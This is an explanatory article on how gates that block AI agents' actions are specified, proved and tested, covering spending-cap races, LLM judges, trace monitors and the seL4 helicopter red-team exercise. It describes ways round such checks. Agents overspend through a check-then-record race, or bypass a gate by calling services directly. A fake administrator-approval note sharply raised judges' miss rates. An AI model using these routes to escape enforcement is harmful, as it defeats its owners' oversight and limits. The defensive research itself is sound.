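# Formal invariants for systems that block an AI agent's actions, and how they are proved and tested

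## What an invariant is and how one can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model writes a request to send an email, run a command or pay a bill, and a piece of code called a tool performs the action. An agent with more tools can take over more work and do more harm. It may misunderstand its user or follow a hostile instruction planted in a web page, an attack called prompt injection. It may also belong to a company that earns a commission on what it buys. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that training can make an agent more likely to keep to an agreement but cannot guarantee that it will.

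In runtime enforcement, software placed between the agent and the world refuses actions that break a rule, so enforcement does not rely on the agent's good behaviour. The enforcement layer is all the software in this position that can refuse an action, and the gate is the component inside it that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. Some designers build the gate around an invariant, an exact statement that must be true at every moment of every run, whatever the agent tries.

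The idea of such a gate is older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers whose users held different security clearances, might be malicious, and could write and run their own programs. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must also always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. Finally, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works. Anderson compared GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, with these requirements. Most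 of it ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's memory checks, and with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

### States, traces and invariants

Suppose a gate lets an agent pay out at most 100 a day. The terms for reasoning about it come from the study of concurrent programs, in which several things happen at once, and *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) sets them out in full. A state assigns a value to each of the system's variables. The gate needs only one variable, *spent*, the amount paid out since midnight. A trace (Lamport's word is "behavior") is the sequence of states and actions in one run. If the agent asks to pay 40, then 50, then 20, *spent* goes from 0 to 40 to 90 and stays at 90, because the gate refuses the last request.

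An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Here it is *spent* ≤ 100. The claim covers all possible traces, including those nobody has thought of. Lamport says he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time. Extensive testing can achieve that for many programs, but usually not for concurrent ones, because the number of possible orders of events is enormous and a small change of hardware can produce an order that never occurred before.

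An invariant is the simplest kind of safety property. A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken at some finite point in a run, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, if the agent ever pays out more than 100, there is a first payment that took the total over 100. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the gate paying every request that fits under the cap. No finite part of a run can violate that, since the payment might still come. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced the two terms for essentially different things that one must prove about a program. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the gate must pay within an hour, a violation is visible when the hour is up.

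The distinction matters for gates because, as Lamport notes, a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. A gate that refuses every payment never exceeds the cap, but the invariant is then vacuous, meaning it is true only because the situation it covers never arises. Lamport therefore recommends checking some liveness properties too, if only to catch a mathematical description that mistakenly rules out the runs in which things could go wrong.

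Some safety properties concern the order of events, such as "no payment to a new supplier before a manager has approved it". The current value of *spent* is not enough to determine whether a payment obeys that rule. Lamport's solution is to add a variable that records the relevant part of the past, in this case a yes-or-no value for each supplier. The rule can then be stated in terms of the current state and the next step. A gate that enforces the rule must store the same information. The next section covers which rules a gate can enforce.

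### Proof by induction, and a race

The payment gate follows three rules. At the start, *spent* is 0. When the agent asks to pay an amount *a*, the gate checks whether *spent* + *a* ≤ 100. If so, it pays and adds *a* to *spent*; otherwise, it refuses and leaves *spent* unchanged. At midnight, it resets *spent* to 0.

To prove an invariant by induction, one shows that it is true in the first state and that every permitted step preserves it. Here *spent* starts at 0, so the invariant is true in the first state. Now suppose *spent* ≤ 100 in some later state. If the gate pays, the new value is *spent* + *a*, which the test has just shown to be at most 100. If the gate refuses, the value does not change. At midnight, the value resets to 0. These are the only possible steps, so *spent* ≤ 100 holds in every reachable state. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its requests, so it holds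 even if the agent is confused, hijacked or hostile.

But the proof treats testing a request and updating the record as a single step. Real software often does them separately. It checks the balance, calls a payment service, waits for an answer and then updates the record. A second request can arrive before that update. Suppose the agent has already spent 60 and sends two requests for 30 at nearly the same time.

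| Event | *spent* | Approved, not yet recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the requests | 60 | 0 |
| The gate checks request A: 60 + 30 ≤ 100 | 60 | 30 |
| The gate checks request B: 60 + 30 ≤ 100 | 60 | 60 |
| The gate pays and records A | 90 | 30 |
| The gate pays and records B | 120 | 0 |

Each request passed a correct test, and the agent has paid out 120. The induction fails at the recording step, which now adds 30 to *spent* without a test of its own. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which event comes first.

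The record itself can also be wrong. Lamport gives the example of several processes that each add 1 to a shared number by first reading it and then writing back the new value. With *N* processes, the final number can be anything from 1 to *N*, because processes that read the same old value overwrite each other's updates. If the payment gate updates its record that way, both requests can read 60 and write 90. The agent has still paid out 120, but the record shows 90, so an auditor who checks the invariant against the record finds nothing wrong.

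The race happens in practice. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports of AI agents that overran their spending limits, and 11 entries in the catalogue follow this pattern. Khan then reproduced the race with three agents running at once under a shared cap of 60 units, each making one language model call that cost 23. In all 30 runs, the three agents passed the check before any of them recorded its cost, so together they spent 69. With a lock around the check and a reservation made in advance, this happened in none. The runs were nearly identical by design, with the language model's randomness turned off, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. One of the safe versions also shows why liveness matters. It split the cap into three shares of 20, each smaller than the estimated cost of a call, so it refused all three agents and they did no work.

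Errors of this kind are called time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents a benchmark of 66 tasks in which an agent itself can make this error, for instance by inspecting a file that someone then swaps. The paper's three countermeasures together reduced the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The problem is easier for the payment gate because its designers control the record it checks.

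They can fix the gate by making it reserve the money during the check. The gate keeps a second variable, *reserved*, for money it has approved but not yet paid. It tests whether *spent* + *reserved* + *a* ≤ 100 and, if so, adds *a* to *reserved* in the same indivisible step. When the payment goes through, the gate moves *a* from *reserved* to *spent*. In the example, request A raises *reserved* to 30, and request B fails the test because 60 + 30 + 30 is 120.

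The statement *spent* ≤ 100 is still true of the repaired gate, but induction can no longer establish it directly. A state with *spent* at 100 and *reserved* at 30 satisfies the statement, and the next payment would break it. The gate never reaches such a state, but a proof has to show that. The solution is to prove the stronger statement *spent* + *reserved* ≤ 100, where *reserved* is the sum of the outstanding reservations, none of which is negative. Approval preserves this statement because of the test, and payment preserves it because it moves money from *reserved* to *spent*. Since *reserved* is never negative, *spent* ≤ 100 follows. Lamport calls a statement that passes both parts of the induction an inductive invariant, and finding one is usually the hard part of the work.

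*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for AI agents, makes the same distinction between a preflight check that holds no quota and a durable reservation that the runtime records before it sends the call. It also covers a case that the simple repair leaves open, where the connection fails after the call has gone out and nobody knows whether the action took place. Unless it has a better measurement, the runtime then counts the full reservation against the budget, which may waste part of the budget but cannot exceed it.

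### Four ways of checking

The induction above is a deductive proof. It covers every amount, any number of requests and every order of events that the rules allow. Such a proof is usually about a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. For the payment gate, the model is the three rules. When the race occurred, the proof was still correct, but the software did not match the model. Some tools prove statements about source code instead. A compiler does this in a limited way when it checks types. Khan wrote a library in the language Rust in which a budget is a value that code can hand over but not copy, and the compiler rejected all three attempts to write the racy program with it. Khan leaves open whether the cap also holds for the compiled program. The main objection to proof has long been the effort it takes. Lamport judges that machine-checked proofs take more time than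 engineers generally have, while Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is now removing that obstacle.

Exhaustive search also works on a model, but a program called a model checker does it. The program starts from the first state, follows every possible step, and tests the invariant in each state it reaches. To keep the number of states manageable, the engineer fixes a small instance. For the racy gate, the instance could be four requests in a day, each for 30. Each request is waiting, approved, paid or refused, so there are at most 256 states, and the search finds a trace of eight steps that ends with 120 paid, above the limit of 100. With only three requests, the search finds no violation, because three payments of 30 cannot exceed 100. A search that finds no violation therefore covers only the instance searched, and the engineer has to judge whether the invariant also holds in larger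 ones. Running the same search on a deliberately faulty model, called a broken variant, at least shows whether the check can detect a violation.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, used this method on five protocols through which AI agents call tools and delegate tasks to one another. They wrote eleven security principles as invariants, such as that an agent can never delegate a power it was not given. Their models contained two or three agents and two capabilities, and the search found 33 violations. A violation in a model may come from a modelling mistake rather than a flaw in the protocol, so they keep a separate category for such mistakes. They also turned the traces that broke an invariant into tests and replayed them on live software.

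Testing runs the code itself. In property-based testing, the programmer writes down a property, and a tool generates many random inputs to find one that breaks it. For the payment gate, the tool would send thousands of random sequences of amounts and compare the total paid with 100 after each request. Testing covers only the runs it tries. If the tool sends requests one after another, it will never trigger the race. Even simultaneous requests may not be enough. When Khan varied the cap, the racy code overspent at caps of 50 and 60 but never at 69 or 100, since three calls cost exactly 69, so a test suite that used only a cap of 100 would have missed the bug. Random inputs are better at finding values that the programmer did not think of, such as a negative payment. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a software library for AI agents, reports an error of this type. An agent could give part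 of its budget to a helper, and the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 could give its helper −50 and keep 150. The developers fixed this in the next version. Lamport insists that a proof should state even dull conditions such as "this value is a natural number", because errors tend to occur where people think a condition is too obvious to write down.

An adversarial scenario is a test in which a person, a script or another AI agent tries to make the system break a stated rule. It examines the running system together with its surroundings. The attacker's goal is to get more than 100 out of the account by any means, such as sending twenty requests at once, cutting the connection between payment and record, editing the file that holds *spent*, or finding the payment service's password and calling the service directly. The three-rule model does not include the last two attacks,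 so neither proof nor search on that model can find them. However, a scenario tests only what the attacker tries, and much depends on who designs it. Anderson found the evidence from hired attackers, then called "tiger teams", to be lopsided, because a successful attack reveals a flaw but an unsuccessful one does not show whether the system is secure.

### Three questions to ask of every system

A gate can pass all four checks and still let an agent pay out 200 in two minutes. The gate allows a payment of 100 at 23:59, resets *spent* at midnight, and allows another 100 at 00:01. The invariant holds throughout, but it is the wrong one for an owner who wants to limit the loss from a hijacked agent. Whether the invariant expresses what people want, whether the gate satisfies it, and whether every effect on the world passes through the gate are therefore three separate questions.

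No proof about the gate can establish what people want. This is true even of the system that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, whose guarantees are otherwise strong. The agent must submit each tool call with a proof that the call complies with a contract, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. In their main example, a family hires an agent to book a trip, with at most 2,000 euros in commitments and only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The rating comes from a language model that both parties chose in advance. The hotel rule applies only to the recorded rating, so a bad hotel with a recorded 8 satisfies it. The budget clause counts fees, but it protects the family only if the amount in a booking is the most that the hotel can charge. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

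Proof, search and testing are ways to check whether the gate satisfies the invariant, but the answer depends on which version of the gate was examined. Anderson asked for separate demonstrations that the model is secure and that the system as built corresponds to the model. Computer scientists call a proven match between a detailed system and a simpler description a refinement. Without a refinement, a theorem about the three rules is only indirect evidence about the software that moves the money. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly but that the proof does not cover. Khan is unusually open about what this includes. The cap check is one line of arithmetic, but it relies on the provider reporting its charges truthfully and on an estimate of each call's cost, which Khan tested but could not prove. The estimate can fail altogether for language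 models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output does not bound.

The last question is whether every effect on the world passes through the gate. This condition is called complete mediation, or effect exclusivity in some papers. A forbidden effect that happens despite the enforcement layer is a bypass. For example, an agent that has a company credit card number and can fill in web forms could spend money without going through the payment gate, even if the gate works perfectly. Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked is the same condition, and it depends on the whole system around the gate. Ciliberto and colleagues meet it for the family's passport by keeping the document inside the Airlock. The agent can ask a tool to send the passport but never receives its contents, and every tool that can send it logs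 the recipient. Zheng and Zhang found that the condition easily fails when engineers connect systems. In one of their models, a request that needs the user's consent under one protocol can travel through a second protocol that has no consent step. They checked 21 invariants on five such combinations, and 20 failed in ways that no analysis of a single protocol could have detected.

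## Which rules a gate can enforce: an assistant that sends email and money

The payment gate enforces one rule about one number, but owners of AI agents want many other kinds of rules, some of which no gate can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explores these limits with an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes its access.

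A program can check the transfer cap exactly. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, much like the variable *spent*, and relies on a trusted clock for the date. The revocation rule needs only a yes-or-no value that flips when the user revokes access. The privacy rule is harder because, although a program can compare an address with a list, whether a message contains personal data depends on what its words mean. "The tenant in flat 4 has missed two payments" names nobody but may still identify someone. The gate has to send such questions to a judge, usually a language model that gives each proposed action a risk score, and judges make mistakes. We first consider what a gate can enforce when every answer it receives is correct.

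### Stopping a program and holding actions back

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and can respond to an imminent violation only by stopping the program. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. First, each run must keep or break the rule on its own, because a monitor sees only one run. Second, later steps must not be able to repair a violation, because the monitor has to stop a run that breaks the rule in case the program ends before the repair. Third, every violation must occur within a finite number of steps, because the monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

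A monitor that observes only one run of a program cannot enforce some rules that matter for privacy. One such rule is that an outsider must learn nothing about a secret from the program's output. Whether the output reveals anything depends on what it would have been if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example that a program may send nothing after it has read a file, but then it also blocks harmless messages.

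There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. For example, it cannot ensure that nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer, because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it later. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is a liveness property, not a safety property. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment back while the program continues as if the money had been sent. The automaton releases the payment and the confirmation together once the program issues the confirmation, and never sends the payment if no confirmation comes.

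This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, provided that a program can check the rule on any finite run and that doing nothing satisfies it. Under a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to points at which the run so far obeys the rule. The automaton releases what it holds at each such point. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some other rules. A rule that the program must eventually close each resource it opens is not a renewal property, because the program might always open a new resource before it closes the previous one. The same problem would arise if every payment needed its own confirmation and the payments overlapped forever.

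Holding actions back also works only if nothing outside the monitor needs to see them in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, if the assistant needs the bank's receipt to write a confirmation, a gate that holds the payment until the confirmation is written will wait forever. If the gate pays at once and no confirmation follows, it cannot reverse the payment.

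### What a gate can enforce when every answer is correct

A gate is sound if the actions it lets through always obey the rule, and transparent if it does not interfere with runs that already obey the rule. A gate can be sound by refusing everything or transparent by allowing everything, but it will then usually fail the other requirement. Ligatti and colleagues apply transparency to the run as a whole, so a gate may delay actions if the same ones eventually go through. Ray requires the gate to let each action through immediately and unaltered as long as the agent's proposals obey the rule. The edit automaton that holds a payment back fails this stricter test.

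Ray's Theorem 1 covers gates that decide before an action takes effect and store information in a fixed set of memory cells and in counters, such as one for each recipient. They may also ask a fixed list of questions of an oracle, an imaginary judge that is always right. Such a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine of the same kind can tell whether any finite sequence of actions still complies. The theorem assumes that at least one run satisfies the rule.

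One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The machine that recognises compliant sequences runs alongside the agent, and the gate refuses any action that would make the machine reject the sequence. The gate therefore lets no violation through, and it never refuses an action from an agent that obeys the rule.

For the other direction, suppose that a sound and transparent gate existed for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule even though every finite beginning of it could still have continued in a way that obeyed the rule. Paying and never confirming is such a run. If the agent proposes the actions of this run one by one, each action leaves a history that is also the beginning of some run that obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow it. The gate therefore allows the whole run even though it breaks the rule, so the gate cannot be sound.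 The gate also serves as the recognising machine that the theorem requires, if its first refusal in a sequence of actions counts as rejecting the sequence. Ray shows that neither random decisions nor the power to replace one action with another extends the range of enforceable rules.

A rule can be easy to enforce but hard to analyse. People who write rules would like a tool that warns them when a rule is vacuous, meaning that it can never block anything. Ray proves that no such tool can work for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks something exactly when a given program halts. No general method can decide whether programs halt.

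The question is decidable if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the records for different recipients do not interact. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so there are finitely many cases. Because the records are independent, the analysis needs to follow only one recipient. The analysis needs a modest amount of memory but may take a long time. The transfer cap and the revocation rule both qualify, because a new day opens a new counter instead of resetting the old one. The repaired payment gate does not qualify as written, because *reserved* goes down when a payment goes through. A single counter for *spent* + *reserved* would qualify if the gate never cancelled a reservation. These proofs are on paper, and Ray also wrote a script that compares the simplified counters with the real ones for caps up to three.

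### When the judge makes mistakes

Enforcing the privacy rule involves a tradeoff between two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of violations the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it blocks. If the gate blocks every action that scores above some threshold, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and these pairs of rates form a frontier.

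The frontier is the best that any rule using the same information can achieve, including rules that combine scores or add randomness, so no wrapper around the judge can beat it without new information. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule blocks the cases whose evidence is most typical of violations compared with legitimate actions. Only new information can improve the frontier. Ray tested one kind, who had asked for an action, with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted text. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the context was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both calls the same score in the rest, so the benefit of extra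 information depends on whether the judge can use it.

In practice nobody knows exactly where the frontier lies, but conformal calibration can set the threshold from a sample of known violations. To keep the miss rate of a single decision below 5%, the judge scores *n* violations, and the owner sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.05 × (*n* + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. The certificate holds for any distribution of scores, provided that future violations are statistically interchangeable with those in the sample. It limits the average miss rate over many samples and many future cases, but does not limit false blocks. With fewer than 19 violations the position is zero and the gate must block everything, which satisfies the certificate but makes the agent useless. For tasks of several steps, Ray divides the permitted miss rate by the number of steps,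 so a 20-step task with a 5% limit requires 399 known violations before the gate can allow anything. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, but requires a sample of whole tasks that resemble future ones.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The probability that a judge scored a random violation above a random legitimate request ranged from 66% to 86%, where 50% is guessing. Larger models were not consistently better. No judge was reliably better than the reference model, Gemma-2-9B, though the sample was too small to show that they were equally good. With a 5% limit on missed violations, all 23 calibrated gates blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations was too small a sample for calibration. With a 10% limit, the gate using Gemma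 missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. Judges may do better with more context, since these saw only the text of each instruction, and some attackers' goals look harmless on their own.

The certificate for ordinary violations also doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose violations unlike those in the sample. Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the judges read, without changing the violation itself. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges, and Gemma's went from 23% to 80%. The other three, including two Claude models, showed no reliable change. If the owner knows the most an attacker can raise the miss rate at each step, the owner can calibrate to a stricter limit that allows for it. But testing attacks gives only a lower bound on that maximum, and proving an upper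 bound remains an open problem. The note has no effect on the transfer cap or the revocation rule, because those checks don't take it as input.

All these results rest on the assumption that blocking an action does not change what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without a gate but differently after a refusal, with one giving up and the other trying a new violation. Runs without a gate cannot distinguish them, so a gate has to be tested in operation. Ray ran a small agent under attack through 949 AgentDojo tasks with no gate, and again with each of two gates.

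| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. In the largest group, 560 office tasks, no attack ever succeeded, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the completion rate from 26% to 16%. The lighter gate's effect could be due to chance. Ray then reran the 389 tasks in the other three groups and compared the results task by task. 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as proof that a refusal can divert an agent into a different attack. Some may be due to chance, however, since the same tasks without a gate produced 45 successful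 attacks in the first run and 38 in the second.

### A gate that judges whole runs

Some violations are not visible in any single action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to find moving objects, and checked the format of the final result. Every call looked correct, but the agent never validated the estimate, which the rules required it to do before using it.

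VIGIL records each tool call with its arguments and results. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written rules that come with an agent's tools into a small formal language that can express rules such as "never X" or "X only after Y, for the same file". A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the record and the next proposed call against each rule. If a rule conflicts with them, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the step at fault. The language can also express "Y must follow every X", but VIGIL can check that only when the run ends, too late to prevent a violation.

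Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It detected 69 of these, a recall of 95.8%, and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 harmless runs, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 89.6%. AgentSpec and Progent, which check each call as the agent proposes it, detected 34 and 40 violations. Claude Opus 4.6, judging whole runs, detected 48 with 5 false alarms. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL did only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6. Precision depends on how common violations are. If only one run in 100 broke a rule and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

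The solver's logic is exact, so the errors arise before it runs. In one case, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but VIGIL detected only that the agent had started a script. In another, the rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the move of a single appointment. The guarantee therefore depends on a complete record and a faithful translation. Translation also takes most of the time, about 4 seconds per run, against 0.27 seconds for the solver. Li and colleagues also ran 216 tasks with tools from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, using harmless stand-ins for outside commands. They confirmed 34 of VIGIL's 44 alarms as violations.

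### Combining gates

An organisation may want separate gates for money, privacy and permissions. Schneider showed that if each gate can only stop the program, together they enforce all of their rules. Besanson's *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) extends this to gates that keep their own records, such as remaining budgets. If no gate alters the proposed action, the order of the gates makes no difference, and adding a gate never makes the system more permissive.

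When a gate can correct an action, checking the action only once at each gate may not be enough. In Besanson's simulation of a purchasing agent, one gate replaces unreliable prices with trusted ones. In one case, this raised an order's value from 31.06 to 40.02 after another gate had approved it under a limit of 35.54, so the order went out above the limit. In a scenario built to provoke this error, checking each order only once let through 239 such orders out of 10,164. The system can prevent the error by making the correction, recalculating everything that depends on it, and checking the final action at every gate again. With this procedure, no order broke any gate's rule in 30 simulations. Besanson's proof depends on seven assumptions, including that corrections eventually stop and that no gate's records change between the last check and the action.

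When two gates make corrections, the result can depend on which runs first. Besanson combined the price correction with a gate that shrinks an order to fit the budget, and in 86 of 243 test cases the final order depended on the sequence. If the budget gate runs first, it uses the wrong price, and nothing makes it recalculate after the price is corrected. The owner therefore has to choose the sequence deliberately, as part of the policy.

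Each gate also needs enough information to apply its rule. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) proves that a gate cannot be exact if it cannot distinguish two histories that require different answers. Even removing irrelevant events can cause this. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, filtering out some events can make an old approval look recent. A gate that treats a refused attempt as a permanent violation will refuse every later request, including legitimate ones. But resetting the gate after each refusal may erase the fact that the user has revoked access. Ferrando suggests that a gate that must keep working should judge each request against the effects that have actually occurred, while a separate log records the attempts.

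Ferrando then proves that forbidden effects cannot occur if every effect passes through a gate, the gate rejects every forbidden one, any rejection or failure blocks the action, and the system handles one action at a time. When actions overlap, the check and the release must form one indivisible step, as in the repaired payment gate, unless a separate argument shows the overlap is harmless. An ordered log of events is not enough to make overlapping actions safe, and Besanson's theorem does not cover them either.

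## Attacking software already proved correct: a helicopter, a compiler and three distributed systems

Ferrando's theorem assumes that every effect passes through a gate. On a real computer, the operating system's kernel usually has to enforce this, because it controls other programs' access to memory and devices. If an agent can overwrite the gate's memory or reach the network card directly, a proof about the gate provides little assurance. Researchers have proved such a kernel correct, and professional attackers have spent weeks trying to get past it. Others have searched for bugs in a verified compiler and three verified distributed systems.

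### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to a few basic mechanisms such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. At about 10,000 lines of C code, it comes close to the monitor that Anderson wanted, one small enough to analyse completely. A program can use a region of memory or a message channel only if it has a capability for it, which is a reference to the object combined with a set of access rights.

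*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes what the kernel's developers proved. Their foundation is functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what the kernel's specification allows. This is a refinement, in the terms used earlier. The developers then proved an invariant they call authority confinement, which means that no component can gain more access than the system's access policy gives it. They also proved integrity, which means that no component can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.

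Confidentiality, the corresponding rule for reading, means that no component can learn anything about another without permission. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce such a rule by watching a single run. A proof can establish the rule because it covers all the kernel's runs and can compare them. The seL4 proof covers leaks through data the kernel stores, but not leaks through the timing of events.

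seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be right for the theorems to apply. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code must be correct, as must the handling of the processor's caches. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or must behave, since they could overwrite the kernel itself.

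The configuration must be correct too. The kernel enforces whatever policy it receives, even if that policy mistakenly lets an untrusted program write to a critical one. A system like the aircraft described below contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up by hand. The developers therefore built a tool that takes a diagram of components and connections and generates both the configuration and a proof that it matches the diagram. They also proved the correctness of a precise model of the program that installs the configuration at start-up, but not of the program's code.

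### A red team with a foothold in the camera

The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicles that could withstand hackers. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. According to Fisher, in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, the team had all the relevant source code and documentation and took part in design meetings.

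Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised the unmodified helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in other companies' components. Each aircraft had a flight computer that steered it and a mission computer that communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The helicopter's mission computer ran one large program on Linux, so an attacker who broke into any part of that program could reach the rest.

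The engineers ran the program on seL4 and divided it into isolated partitions. They rewrote critical functions, such as communication and cryptography, in a language that rules out common memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in its own partition. They expected this partition to have vulnerabilities, so a trusted component checked anything it sent to the rest of the system.

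DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the modified helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team root access (full administrator rights) to the camera partition, so that it could run any code there. The team tried to get into the other partitions and disrupt the helicopter's operation, but never got out of the camera partition.

In February 2017 the team attacked the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA reports two pilots). Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks. In one, a rigged device in a USB socket injected a virus designed to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route to take it into simulated forbidden airspace. Both failed against the final version, and although the attackers compromised some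 subsystems, the helicopter kept flying safely. On the quadcopter, attacks over the radio link gave the attackers complete control of the unprotected version but had no effect on the verified one.

Giving the attackers a foothold tested isolation much better than the six weeks of attacks from outside. An outside attack can fail before it reaches the partition boundary, and then it doesn't test the boundary. The integrity theorem covers a component that is already hostile, so the direct way to test it is to supply one. The foothold also saved the team from searching for a Linux vulnerability that everybody assumed existed. An AI agent behind a gate starts in a similar position, since it already runs code inside the system that is supposed to contain it.

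### What the guarantee left out

DARPA writes that the attackers in the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck". Its later paper, *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, goes further and claims that proving software does what it should, and nothing it should not, "implies someone cannot hack it". The red team was more careful in its final report, calling the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack".

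The evidence that the kernel contained the red team comes from both the attack and the proofs. The kernel's developers say that they had connected their proofs to the security analysis of the whole system only informally, and that their proofs about communication code did not cover every type of connection. When they wrote, the full set of proofs applied to the kernel on ARMv7 processors, but they had proved only functional correctness for the version that uses those processors' support for virtual machines. Since the camera software ran in a virtual machine, the integrity theorem does not seem to have covered the version of the kernel that contained the red team.

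The requirements also deliberately left out some attacks. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, because it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate operator of a military aircraft can do. They excluded radio jamming because no onboard software can prevent it.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that first assumption matters. A stealthy attack uses commands that are correctly formed and authenticated but still harm the drone. ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program, would open a drone's parachute during a climb, although its documentation rules this out. In PX4, another autopilot, an operator can adjust about 200 settings by radio. When two pitch-control settings were high, the drone crashed at a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second. The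 default limit is 220, but PX4 accepts any limit up to 1,800. An attacker can therefore crash the drone with a series of commands that each pass the range check.

These attacks worked on ordinary autopilots, and nobody has shown that they work on the HACMS helicopter. But the HACMS theorems would not stop an attack of this kind. According to Fisher, one of the proved properties was that the vehicle acts on every authenticated message it receives. It would therefore also act on authenticated messages from an attacker who had taken over the ground station.

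Amorim and colleagues combine seL4 with a runtime monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules about order and permitted values. Without seL4's isolation, an attacker with root access to the drone's operating system could bypass the monitor and send messages directly to the autopilot. seL4 provides complete mediation, which means every message to the autopilot must pass through DATUM. DATUM then blocks commands that break its rules, since a harmful command can still arrive by the approved route. They built this design for both autopilots on emulated hardware.

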